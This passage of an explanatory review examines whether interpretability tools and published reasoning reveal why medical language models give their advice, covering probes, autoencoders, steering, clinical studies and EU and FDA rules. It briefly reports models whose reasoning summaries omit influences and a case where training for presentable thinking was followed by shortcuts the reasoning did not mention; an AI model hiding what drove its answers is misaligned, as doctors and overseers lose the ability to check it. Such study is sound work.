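The phrase search also missed many good replies because it looked mainly for advice addressed to the patient. The prompt said that a care coordinator had shared the message, so Qwen often wrote about the patient in the third person, as in "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search raised Qwen's measured sensitivity to 72.9%, which narrows the gap from 53 points to 25 even when calculated by the original subtraction.

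The probe's score has a problem too, because the cases came from two sources:

| | Hazard | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician for the study | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages from a Medicaid programme | 12 | 188 |

A case that a physician composes probably differs from a real message in length, layout and spelling. A probe could learn to recognise these differences and do well without detecting any danger. Suppose it simply called every physician-written case a hazard and every real message benign. The following calculation is this reference's own, from the published counts:

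sensitivity = 132 ÷ 144 = 91.7%

specificity (the share of benign cases correctly called benign) = 188 ÷ 256 = 73.4%

AUROC = (91.7% + 73.4%) ÷ 2 = 82.6%, or about 0.83

The average equals the AUROC because a yes-or-no rule has only one cut-off. This rule involves no medicine, but it would classify 320 of the 400 cases correctly, more than Qwen's replies did.

The source of the cases can't fully explain the probe's score of 0.982, so the probe must also have detected something else, which could still have been vocabulary. A probe on the earliest layer, where the model has done very little processing, already reached 0.964. At that layer, the average of the activations over a message is close to a tally of its words. Basu and colleagues could have tested a probe on the physician-written cases alone, or compared it with a classifier that saw only the words, but they report neither.

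### When the words are enough

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether models represent how well the evidence supports a clinical claim, on a scale of high, moderate, low and very low. The study trained probes on 22 open-weight models, compared them with a classifier that saw only the words, and also asked the models to state the grade. The median probe had an AUROC of 0.718 and identified the right grade 47% of the time. The models stated the right grade only 22% of the time, slightly worse than picking one of the four at random.

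The classifier that used only the words reached 0.789, higher than any of the 22 probes, and adding the activations to it didn't improve the result for any model. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the probes on claims from two grading systems and tested them on a third, they did no better than chance. Steering the models along the probes' direction changed their stated certainty no more than steering them in a random direction. Tayebi Arasteh accepts that the signal comes largely from vocabulary but still concludes that the models carry information about evidence that they don't express.

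The accuracy figures only weakly support that conclusion. In the test set, 1,501 of the 3,093 claims had the grade "low", so answering "low" every time would have scored 48.5%, slightly more than the median probe. The probes had learned how common each grade was from 14,425 labelled claims, while the models were given at most eight examples. Rank correlations are more informative because giving every claim the same grade cannot raise them. They were about 0.34 for the probes and close to zero for the stated grades, so the probes detected some of the ordering that the stated grades did not reflect.

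The grades were also hard for a model to determine. About 96% of the graded claims reported the findings of a single trial, and their grades depended on how that trial's risk of bias compared with that of other trials in the collection. A sentence about a trial's findings seldom includes that comparison. About three quarters of the claims graded "high" described practices that later trials had overturned, but kept their grades from before the reversal. The test therefore marked a model wrong if it answered "very low" because a practice had been discredited.

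Tayebi Arasteh proposes using a probe to flag weakly supported claims for review. The median probe classified 70.6% of claims correctly, but flagging every claim would have been correct 72.9% of the time. The probe can still help to rank claims when reviewers have time for only a few, although a program that uses the text would do this about as well without access to the model's activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

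A probe can find only what a researcher has labels for. A sparse autoencoder instead splits activations into parts without being told what to look for. It takes the activations for one token and converts them into a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features alone:

features = ReLU(h × W₁ + b₁)

rebuilt activations = features × W₂ + b₂

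ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the values of W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂. The training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few active features, in the hope that each feature will represent one recognisable thing. A researcher then names a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, one "medical" feature responds strongly to the word "blood" in "white blood cell count". The name is the researcher's interpretation, and the feature may also respond to things she hasn't seen.

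Researchers can raise or lower a feature, convert the list back into activations and let the model continue. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, used this method to try to improve medical reasoning. They began with 63 MedQA questions that OpenAI's o1 had answered incorrectly. In 26 cases the question was at fault because it was ambiguous or lacked a necessary figure. They sorted the other 37 errors into four groups: weighing the patient's information badly, choosing the wrong treatment, reasoning badly about the diagnosis, and getting basic principles wrong, such as those of ethics and statistics.

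They then trained a sparse autoencoder on a different model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. They selected features that were most active around words typical of reasoning and boosted these features at two strengths.

| Accuracy | No steering | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 56.8% | 59.7% | 58.9% |
| PubMedQA | 70.8% | 73.9% | 73.7% |
| MedMCQA | 50.5% | 52.2% | 52.5% |

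The gains on MedQA and PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, were statistically significant, so the intervention affected the model's answers. It is less clear that these particular features caused the gains, because Liu and colleagues didn't try boosting random ones. The steered model also wrote more, and at strength 4 its reasoning on PubMedQA was more than three times as long as without steering.

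Liu and colleagues doubt that the extra length explains the gains, because at any given strength, longer reasoning was no more accurate than shorter reasoning. This evidence is weak, since harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, which could hide a benefit of length. Their better evidence is that strength 4 produced much more text than strength 2 but was no more accurate overall.

The study doesn't show that steering corrects particular kinds of error. Liu and colleagues gave some features names that match their error groups, such as "protocol alignment" for following the proper diagnostic steps. But the errors came from o1 and the features from another model, and the study didn't test whether boosting a feature fixed the matching error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the link between features and errors is conceptual.

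### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

Basu and colleagues tried four steering methods to make models act on hazards they had missed. They used one of the methods on Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts. Steerling caught 51 of the 144 hazards without steering. The researchers report its steering results for the physician-written cases. The table gives the strongest result for each method, along with the random comparison for Steerling.

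| Model and method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching at strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

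With Steerling, the researchers set the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard to various levels. Oddly, the results in the table come from switching those concepts off. Switching off random concepts corrected even more errors, so the changes seem to have come from disturbing the model rather than from anything specific to hazards.

The sparse autoencoder experiment changed none of Qwen's triage results, even when the researchers amplified random features. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The autoencoder may also have been too poor to use. It had 16,384 features but only 62,662 tokens of training text, fewer than four per feature. On average, 1,455 features were active for each token, compared with a median of 57 in the autoencoder that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used for Gemma 3 4B. Features that overlap this much are unlikely to each represent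 a single thing, so this result is weak evidence of what a better autoencoder could do.

The last two methods both calculate the average difference between Qwen's activations for the hazards it caught and for those it missed, then add this difference to the activations at the last token of the prompt. At strength 1, neither method had a net benefit. At strength 10, the steering method corrected 15 more cases than it spoiled. This gain probably depended on the direction added, because at strength 5 the steering method had a net gain of 10 cases, while a random direction had a net loss of 6. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10.

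Even that success is hard to interpret, because Qwen had already given suitable advice in at least 40 of the 79 cases counted as missed hazards. The refined phrase search found 105 detections, while the original search found only 65. In those 40 cases, a "correction" may mean only that Qwen changed "contact the patient's healthcare provider" to "call your doctor". Basu and colleagues say that the faulty original search doesn't bias their estimates because it affected steered and unsteered replies alike. But they also used it to sort the cases from which they calculated the steering direction, so the direction may partly represent a style of wording.

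The comparison also counts only hazards, so a steered model that told every patient to call an ambulance would correct all 79 errors and lose no correct detections. To know whether steering improved Qwen's judgement, a doctor would need to know how many of the 256 benign cases it turned into false alarms.

Basu and colleagues suggest that the knowledge-action gap may be a fundamental property of language models, but two small models and one task can't establish that, especially when the size of the gap is so uncertain. The study shows that a probe can have an excellent score without giving researchers a way to correct the model. Basu and colleagues propose using the probe as a separate monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person. The model wouldn't need to use the probe's signal, but the probe would have to work on real patient messages, which were the source of only 12 of the hazards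 in this study.

### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations for one token and writes a short description. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original activations. Training rewards the pair for a close match:

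share of variation explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average)

The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text before each token, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The training rewards a description for helping the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does. For the woman with the swollen calf, the description "a doctor considering a clot after a flight" might lead the reconstructor to the right activations because it mentions a flight and a clot, even if the model was about to blame a pulled muscle. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly distinguishes a claim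 that is true of an activation from one that describes what the model goes on to compute. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", but the training can't guarantee that the text matches those thoughts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the input text, but they had no direct way to check claims about the model's internal reasoning.

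In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that such invention increases during the usual training and developed a method that limits the increase. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by adding a judge that rewarded accurate ones, but the descriptions became vague when they used the judge throughout training.

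Some descriptions capture something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyme for "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description of its activations before that line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the new line ended in a word such as "mouse" or "house". In a similar medical experiment, researchers would change "clot" to "muscle strain" in a description and check whether the model's advice changed.

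Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the descriptions of activations can show that a hint caused an answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether the answer changed. A judge tried to work out from a description whether the square had caused the wrong answer. The judge's performance improved only early in the autoencoder's training, and none of the researchers' improvements to the method helped.

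Activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. Karvonen and colleagues found that several methods based on activations predicted the effects of changing a prompt no better than reading the transcript did. A doctor who wants to know whether "probable gout" in a referral letter determined the model's diagnosis would therefore probably learn more by deleting those words and asking again than by reading a description of the activations.

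### Where a forced letter takes effect

In a study of two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3-8B, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used all three tools to study why the multiple-choice format changes triage advice. They considered whether the format changes how the model represents the patient's case or only how the model converts that representation into an answer.

The researchers trained probes to detect whether emergency care was an acceptable answer, as it was in 28 of the 60 cases. They read the activations over the patient's message and at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer.

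| AUROC | Message, forced letter | Message, free text | Last token, forced letter | Last token, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

The probes could read urgency from the patient's message almost equally well in both formats because the model's activations over the message were bound to be nearly identical. A language model computes the activations for each token from that token and the ones before it. In both formats, the patient's message came before any instructions about letters, so those instructions could not affect the activations over the message. The tiny differences come from rounding and from how the software splits the text into tokens. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that some similarity is guaranteed. They also show that the medical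 features they selected respond most strongly within the patient's message, which confirms that those features track clinical content. This finding doesn't show that the format leaves the model's later assessment of the case unchanged.

The last token is more informative because the model has read the instructions by then. Urgency was harder to read from the activations there, although the drop in scores was not statistically significant for the smaller Gemma model. But the scores were about as low when the model answered in free text as when it had to answer with a letter, so the drop alone can't explain why the two formats lead to different advice.

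The result for Qwen3-8B also shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks the information. The probe at the last token did no better than chance, yet the model chose an acceptable letter in 45 of the 60 cases. Those cases included 5 of the 8 in which the patient only needed to monitor themselves at home, so the model wasn't recommending a doctor to everyone. Some information about urgency must have reached the answer in a form or by a route that the probe didn't detect.

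The researchers next estimated how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to the choice of letter in the Gemma models. For each feature active at the last token, they calculated

contribution to a letter = strength of the feature × how far its direction points towards that letter

Features that were most active in the multiple-choice instructions, rather than in the patient's message, accounted for 93.2% of the total contribution in the smaller Gemma model and 91.9% in the larger one. The three medical features selected in each model contributed nothing because they were inactive at that token.

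The method cannot establish that the format is as dominant as these percentages suggest. The instructions included the answer options, so a feature that peaks on "go to the emergency department now" counts as a format feature even if it helps the model match an urgent case to the right option. The researchers also chose the medical features for distinguishing medical from non-medical text. All 60 cases were medical, so these features were unlikely to separate A from D.

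The total also counts features the same way whether they help or hinder the chosen letter, and it counts in full a feature that raises all four letters equally. In the larger Gemma model, features that peaked in the patient's message supplied 8.1% of this total but 22.6% of the difference between the chosen letter and the runner-up. The calculation leaves out the later layers, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues state that it doesn't measure causal effects.

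A natural-language autoencoder for the larger Gemma model gave similar results. In all 60 cases, the descriptions at the end of the patient's message were mainly about medicine, while those at the last token of the multiple-choice prompt were mainly about the quiz format and mentioned medicine only secondarily. The details were less reliable. For example, when a patient asked about follow-up after surgery, the description at one answer letter referred to "a moral/ethical dilemma".

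To test causation in the smaller Gemma model, the researchers removed the three features most closely aligned with the difference between formats. In a separate experiment, they steered the model's activations away from the multiple-choice pattern. These interventions changed between 0 and 2 of the 60 answers, and both changed answers were still acceptable. The format features may accompany the choice of letter without causing it. However, removing them altered the activations by only about 0.4% on average, and the strongest steering altered them by less than 7%, so the interventions may have been too small to change the answers. The model may also carry the same information in other features.

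Fraile Navarro and colleagues plan a more direct experiment next. They intend to copy the activations at the last token from a run in one format into a run in the other. If this changed the advice, it would be evidence that the format affects the advice through those activations.

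## What published reasoning can be relied on for

Doctors can't read the activations of a commercial model, and researchers who could read those of smaller models had little success using them to correct missed hazards. A doctor who wants to know why a model recommended something has to work with the text the provider publishes. That text can help her for some purposes even if it is unfaithful.

### Empty summaries in a legal study

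Providers that hide a model's thinking text may return a reasoning summary or nothing. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues recorded how often the summary was empty when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 worked on legal cases (*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, 2026).

Researchers collected 30 recent freedom-of-expression cases decided by the European Court of Human Rights. The model received the Court's summary of the facts, predicted whether the Court had found a violation, and explained why. Of the three prompts, one gave little guidance, one set out a legal expert's four-step method, and one used a method the model had derived from the Court's official guide. Three law students rated the explanations for 22 of the cases.

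| | Little guidance | Expert's method | Method from the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning, average tokens | 1,709 | 2,016 | 3,550 |
| Visible answer, average tokens | 1,341 | 963 | 1,230 |
| Cases with an empty summary | 50% | 20% | 7% |
| Students' rating for thoroughness, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.45 | 4.22 |
| Correct predictions | 82% | 77% | 77% |

With little guidance, the model generated about 1,700 tokens of hidden reasoning per case, but the summary of that reasoning was blank half the time. A lawyer who checked a blank summary for signs that the applicant's nationality had swayed the model would have found none, even if the hidden reasoning contained some. An influence mentioned in a summary is worth checking, but even a full summary may omit one that the hidden reasoning mentioned.

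Raina and colleagues describe the summary as at most a "compressed, possibly unfaithful digest", and they scored only the visible explanation. They compare the hidden reasoning to a student's notes during a test, or to the Court's own undisclosed deliberations. Judges do publish their reasons and keep their discussions private, but lawyers can hold a court to its published reasons in the next case, whereas nothing holds a model to the reasons it gave for its last answer.

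The expert's method raised the students' rating of the explanations from 3.95 to 4.45 but did not improve the predictions, which went from 18 correct out of 22 to 17. Always predicting a violation would also have scored 17. Twenty-two cases are too few to rule out a modest link between the quality of an explanation and the accuracy of its prediction, but a lawyer would have had no reason to trust a prediction more because its explanation was thorough.

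### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

An explanation can also be judged by how it affects its reader. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist reviewed the same 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed a free-text diagnosis for each case.

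A control group of 24 worked without a language model. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis. GPT-4 wrote these explanations on request as part of its visible answer, so they were not thinking text. The researchers did not remove GPT-4's mistakes from the output.

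| | Single diagnosis | Five diagnoses | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first choice) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the control group | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
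| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the control group. It also beat the single-diagnosis group by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Some of that difference may come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 16 cases when it wrote out its steps and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It disappeared when they used only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but this also removed cases where the model's help made a larger difference.

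Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists notice and correct GPT-4's errors. The bottom row of the table supports this only when the steps are compared with the list of five. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time whether it came with steps or with almost nothing. In the step-by-step group, they also followed a right diagnosis slightly more often when its explanation was wrong, which would be surprising if they were using the explanation to judge the advice. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group, so a radiologist could have raised her score just by following it more often.

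The experiment is still good evidence that written steps can improve doctors' decisions under controlled conditions. It provides no evidence that the steps were faithful, because a radiologist could compare them with the image and her own knowledge whether or not they had produced GPT-4's diagnosis.

### Deference to displayed reasoning

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that displayed reasoning can lead readers to give up their own judgement. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" invite a reader to treat the system as something that reasons. That alone doesn't make her defer to it, since she wouldn't ask most people to calculate a drug dose even though they can reason. She defers if she also believes that the system knows more than she does. Its conclusion may then replace her own weighing of the evidence, when it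 should only have added to it.

The paper is a conceptual argument and reports no new experiment. It cites an earlier study in which an AI explanation conflicted with known medical facts, and some participants said "the model must know something I don't". Other work it cites suggests that the effect depends on the reader. In experiments on skin conditions, explanations made lay people more likely to accept wrong advice, while experienced physicians were better at resisting it. Patients may therefore be most at risk, which would fit the finding that lay people trusted Afolabi and colleagues' three models almost equally.

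Lack and colleagues also state that explanations seem to make people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. The radiology results support this for the list of five diagnoses but not for the step-by-step format. Neither format made radiologists better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis than a format with almost no explanation did, so a hospital shouldn't count on explanations to protect its doctors from a model's mistakes.

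### Which steps matter and which ones seem to

A reader who wants to know why a model reached its answer has to work out which parts of the reasoning made a difference. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* tested how well this can be done from the text alone. It defines the importance of a step as

importance = chance of the same final answer just after the step − chance just before it

The researchers estimated each chance by having the model continue 50 times from that point. In one geometry problem, the model's reasoning included two similar second thoughts. The chance didn't change after a proposal to recheck the problem's setup. The other second thought, about the position of one point, led to the discovery of a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

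Steps like the second one were rare. In a small Qwen model's answers to mathematics problems, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Other language models then read the answers and tried to pick out those steps. Without training for the task, the best of them did better than random guessing but fell far short of what the measurements allowed. Training on measured examples helped mainly when the final answer was wrong. Among the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% mattered in wrong answers, but only 8% to 16% did in right ones.

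These readers were not people, and the problems were not medical. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) makes a similar case about human readers, as its title indicates. A logically necessary step can also have zero importance if the model was bound to write it anyway. Even so, a doctor who reads "wait, she is also short of breath" cannot reliably tell from the wording whether the advice changed at that point.

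The same study found that a suggestion in the prompt can make nearly all of the reasoning irrelevant. The researchers gave the small model 100 descriptions of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. When the prompt included a suggested verdict, the model's agreement with that verdict rose from 37% to 95%. Only 15% of its responses contained a step that mattered, compared with 58% without the suggestion. A consultant's opinion in a patient's notes might have a similar effect. If so, even a sentence that openly mentioned the consultant would not have determined the model's answer.

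### What a clinician can do with the text

Suppose the woman with the swollen calf reaches a hospital, and a doctor reads a model's published reasoning about her. It lists her long flight, swollen calf and new breathlessness, describes a clot in the lung as likely and recommends a scan. The doctor can check the listed facts against the notes. She can also notice that the text leaves out the patient's contraceptive pill, which raises the risk of a clot, or find a detail she had overlooked. Inferring why the model recommended the scan is much harder.

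Barez and colleagues hold that written reasoning is not an explanation until someone has tested it against four conditions: each step must make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the reasoning must disclose every critical cause, and the steps should be sound by the standards of the field. In the calf case, the doctor could check the medical soundness by reading, but she would need experiments for the other three. Barez and colleagues object to treating written reasoning as an account of the model's computation, though not to checking its facts or looking for omissions. They found the practice widespread, occurring in 21.7% of the 1,000 papers they classified.

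Lack and colleagues take a stricter view and want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. This would reduce the risk that a doctor defers to the model, but she would also lose a list of facts that she can check in a minute, even if the list doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

Other researchers regard the text as useful but incomplete evidence. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that copies a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data and then explains it with textbook knowledge. The explanation is unfaithful, but a doctor can still use it to understand and verify the diagnosis. Supporters add that on hard problems the written steps can be part of the computation, in which case a doctor could infer something about the model's choice from them. However, a good explanation can hide a systematic error. A model that copies from similar cases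 will also copy when the similarity is misleading, and the textbook explanation won't reveal the mistake.

A third group would judge clinical tools by their results. Lack and colleagues endorse an argument by the philosopher Alex John London, who compares such tools to drugs. Doctors often prescribe a drug without knowing exactly how it works, because good trials show that it helps a certain group of patients. The equivalent for a model is a clinical study showing that using it improves outcomes. Ghassemi and colleagues, whom they also cite, argue that explanations of individual decisions can't replace rigorous validation. On this view, the doctor can still use the text to check facts, but she relies on the tool because of its record and doesn't need to infer why it chose the scan.

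Trial results are the soundest basis for deciding whether a hospital should adopt a tool. They are less helpful to a doctor deciding about one patient, because she can't tell from a good average whether this case is one of the failures. The average also depends on local conditions. A model that copies diagnoses from referral letters would do well in a trial at a hospital where the letters were usually right, and worse at one where they weren't. Trials also take time. The radiology experiment appeared in April 2026 and tested GPT-4, a model from 2023.

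The disagreement is mostly about whether the model's reasons can be inferred from its published reasoning. The evidence here favours Barez and colleagues, since neither readers' impressions nor good results show what an answer depended on.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's rules are about whether people can use a system properly. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for those who deploy them "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Recital 72, which explains the purpose of this duty, adds that deployers should be able to understand how the system works and evaluate it. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively. They must be able to override its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

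These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists medical devices in the second group, whose original deadline was August 2027.

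The wording of Article 13 does not require a stated reason to be the one that produced the output. A manufacturer could argue that a plausible explanation helps doctors interpret a diagnosis, and the radiology experiment would partly support that argument. A critic could reply that a doctor who believes the model relied on the joint fluid, when it relied on the referral letter, has misinterpreted the output and will use the next one inappropriately. This reply fits the article's purpose better, especially the recital's aim that users should understand how the system works. But it is an interpretation, and regulators have not yet applied these duties to such a case.

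### The FDA's test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. The law excludes software for health professionals if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. This guidance was last updated on January 29, 2026 and is not legally binding. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a professional's decision without replacing it. Fourth, it must let the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

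Many uses do not qualify for the exclusion, however the model explains its answer. A tool that reads CT scans, as GPT-4 did for the radiologists, remains a device because it analyses images. Software that advises patients is also a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some products. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. Earlier guidance dealt with urgency mainly under the third criterion, according to the National Law Review. The change fits the FDA's concern about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which the agency expects to grow under time pressure. A model that recommends an immediate scan for a suspected clot would therefore probably not qualify.

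For software that could qualify, the FDA recommends that developers provide much more than a rationale. They should describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, what data they used, and how the software performed in clinical studies. They should also identify the inputs behind a recommendation, point out missing or unexpected patient data, and explain how the logic applied to the individual patient.

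A fluent paragraph about the patient would not be enough by itself. Whether an unfaithful explanation would count towards the criterion depends on what "basis" means. If it means the medical grounds for the recommendation, the crystals in the joint fluid are a good basis for diagnosing gout, and a doctor can review them. If it means what the software used, the explanation fails because it mentions the crystals but omits the letter. The FDA's request for the inputs and the applied logic suggests the second meaning.

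A developer could sincerely believe that its software met the fourth criterion even if the model's stated reasons had little to do with its recommendations. The guidance suggests usability testing in some cases, which can show that doctors understand an explanation but not that the explanation is true. Its section on the criterion doesn't recommend a deletion test or any other experiment on faithfulness.

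### Showing the thinking and flagging disagreement

A hospital that ran an open-weight model could show doctors the thinking text beside the visible answer. This would reveal some influences that the answer leaves out, as Young's hint tests suggest, and some correct diagnoses that the model considered and dropped. None of the studies discussed so far tested whether doctors who see both texts make better decisions. The doctors would have much more to read, and much of it might not matter. The hospital would also have to make sure nobody trained the model to keep its thinking presentable, because Google's accidental penalty was followed by more shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention.

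Software could do the comparison and alert the doctor only when the two texts reach different diagnoses. The difficulty is that real disagreements are probably uncommon and hard to detect automatically. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 answers contradict their thinking. A program catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

true alerts = 20 × 0.80 = 16

false alerts = 980 × 0.05 = 49

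Only about a quarter of the alerts would flag a real mismatch, and doctors might learn to ignore them. Error rates could easily be higher in practice, because both the automatic rules and the clinicians in Adewuyi and colleagues' study had trouble identifying mismatches. An alert also can't help when the deliberation and the written answer give the same unfaithful reason.

### Rerunning the case

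Changing a finding and asking again is the best-supported check, because it measures what the answer depends on and needs no access to the thinking text. It works with any commercial model. The doctor should run both versions several times, since an answer can change by chance, and compare the results:

effect of a finding = share of runs that give the diagnosis with the finding − share that give it without

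Suppose the model diagnoses gout in 9 of 10 runs with the full notes, in 9 of 10 without the laboratory report, and in 2 of 10 without the words "probable gout" in the letter. Removing the report then has no measured effect, while removing those words lowers the rate of gout diagnoses by 70 percentage points. Ten runs are enough to detect an effect that large, but not one of 10 points. As in the redaction test, removing the report may also have no effect because other parts of the notes contain the same clues.

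Asking a model whether a different prompt would have changed its answer is not a reliable test. Zeng and colleagues found that models often mispredicted how a change to a prompt would affect their own answers (cited in Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses*).

A busy doctor won't rerun every case 20 times, and she shouldn't delay emergency care to do so. The method better suits a hospital testing a tool before adopting it. MamaBench, the source of Adewuyi and colleagues' paired cases, shows how to prepare such a test. If two versions of a case differ in a detail that should change the diagnosis, a model that gives the same diagnosis for both has failed to act on that detail. According to the review by Jiang and colleagues, a typical failure was to stay fixed on the original diagnosis. A model that correctly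 changes its diagnosis has responded to the detail, but its explanation may still be unfaithful in other respects.

Asking for the advice twice, once in free text and once as a choice from a list, takes less effort. In the triage experiments, the format could change the measured recommendation, but neither format was consistently safer. If the two answers differ, the doctor knows that the advice is unstable and that she should assess the urgency herself. Agreement tells her little, because both answers can be wrong. The experiments compared formats across many cases and did not test this as a safeguard for individual patients.

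### Clinical reasoning rubrics

In September 2026, Jiang and colleagues proposed a rubric, or scoring guide, for rating responses, which they revised in October. It has seven parts: factual accuracy, the quality of the reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, the handling of time, uncertainty, clinical safety and communication. Raters score each part from 1 to 5 and separately flag any error that could endanger the patient. For example, a response that recommends the right treatment but omits a diagnosis the doctor must not miss loses marks for completeness.

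Jiang and colleagues' rubric, like their earlier review, covers only expressed reasoning, so they call for a separate experiment to test faithfulness by changing the evidence or the reasoning and observing the effect. In the review, they found only one clinical study of this type, by Afolabi and colleagues, although Xu, Bhowal and their colleagues have also run such experiments on medical questions.

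Nobody has yet tested whether different raters would agree when using the new rubric, and results from older ones suggest they might not. IDEA and its revised version were both designed to score the reasoning in notes written by human doctors. The original had reliability coefficients of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect, and the revised version reached 0.84.

Using language models as raters would be cheaper, but their agreement can look better than it is. The usual correction for chance is a statistic called kappa:

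kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two judges who each approve 90% of responses at random will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Judges with the same approval rates who agree on 86% therefore have a kappa of only (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.22. The review cites an audit of 21 judge models in which raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the three language models that scored the explanations in the human rights study were internally consistent but matched the law students' ratings only weakly.

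An average score can hide the most serious omissions. The review describes a study by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote 184 weighted criteria for five difficult scenarios. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety. Jiang and colleagues therefore want a serious omission to cap the total score, so that good marks elsewhere can't make up for it. A rubric with this cap could flag an answer that never tells the woman with the swollen calf to seek emergency care. The hospital would still have to rerun the case without her friend's opinion in the message to find out whether that opinion had caused the omission.
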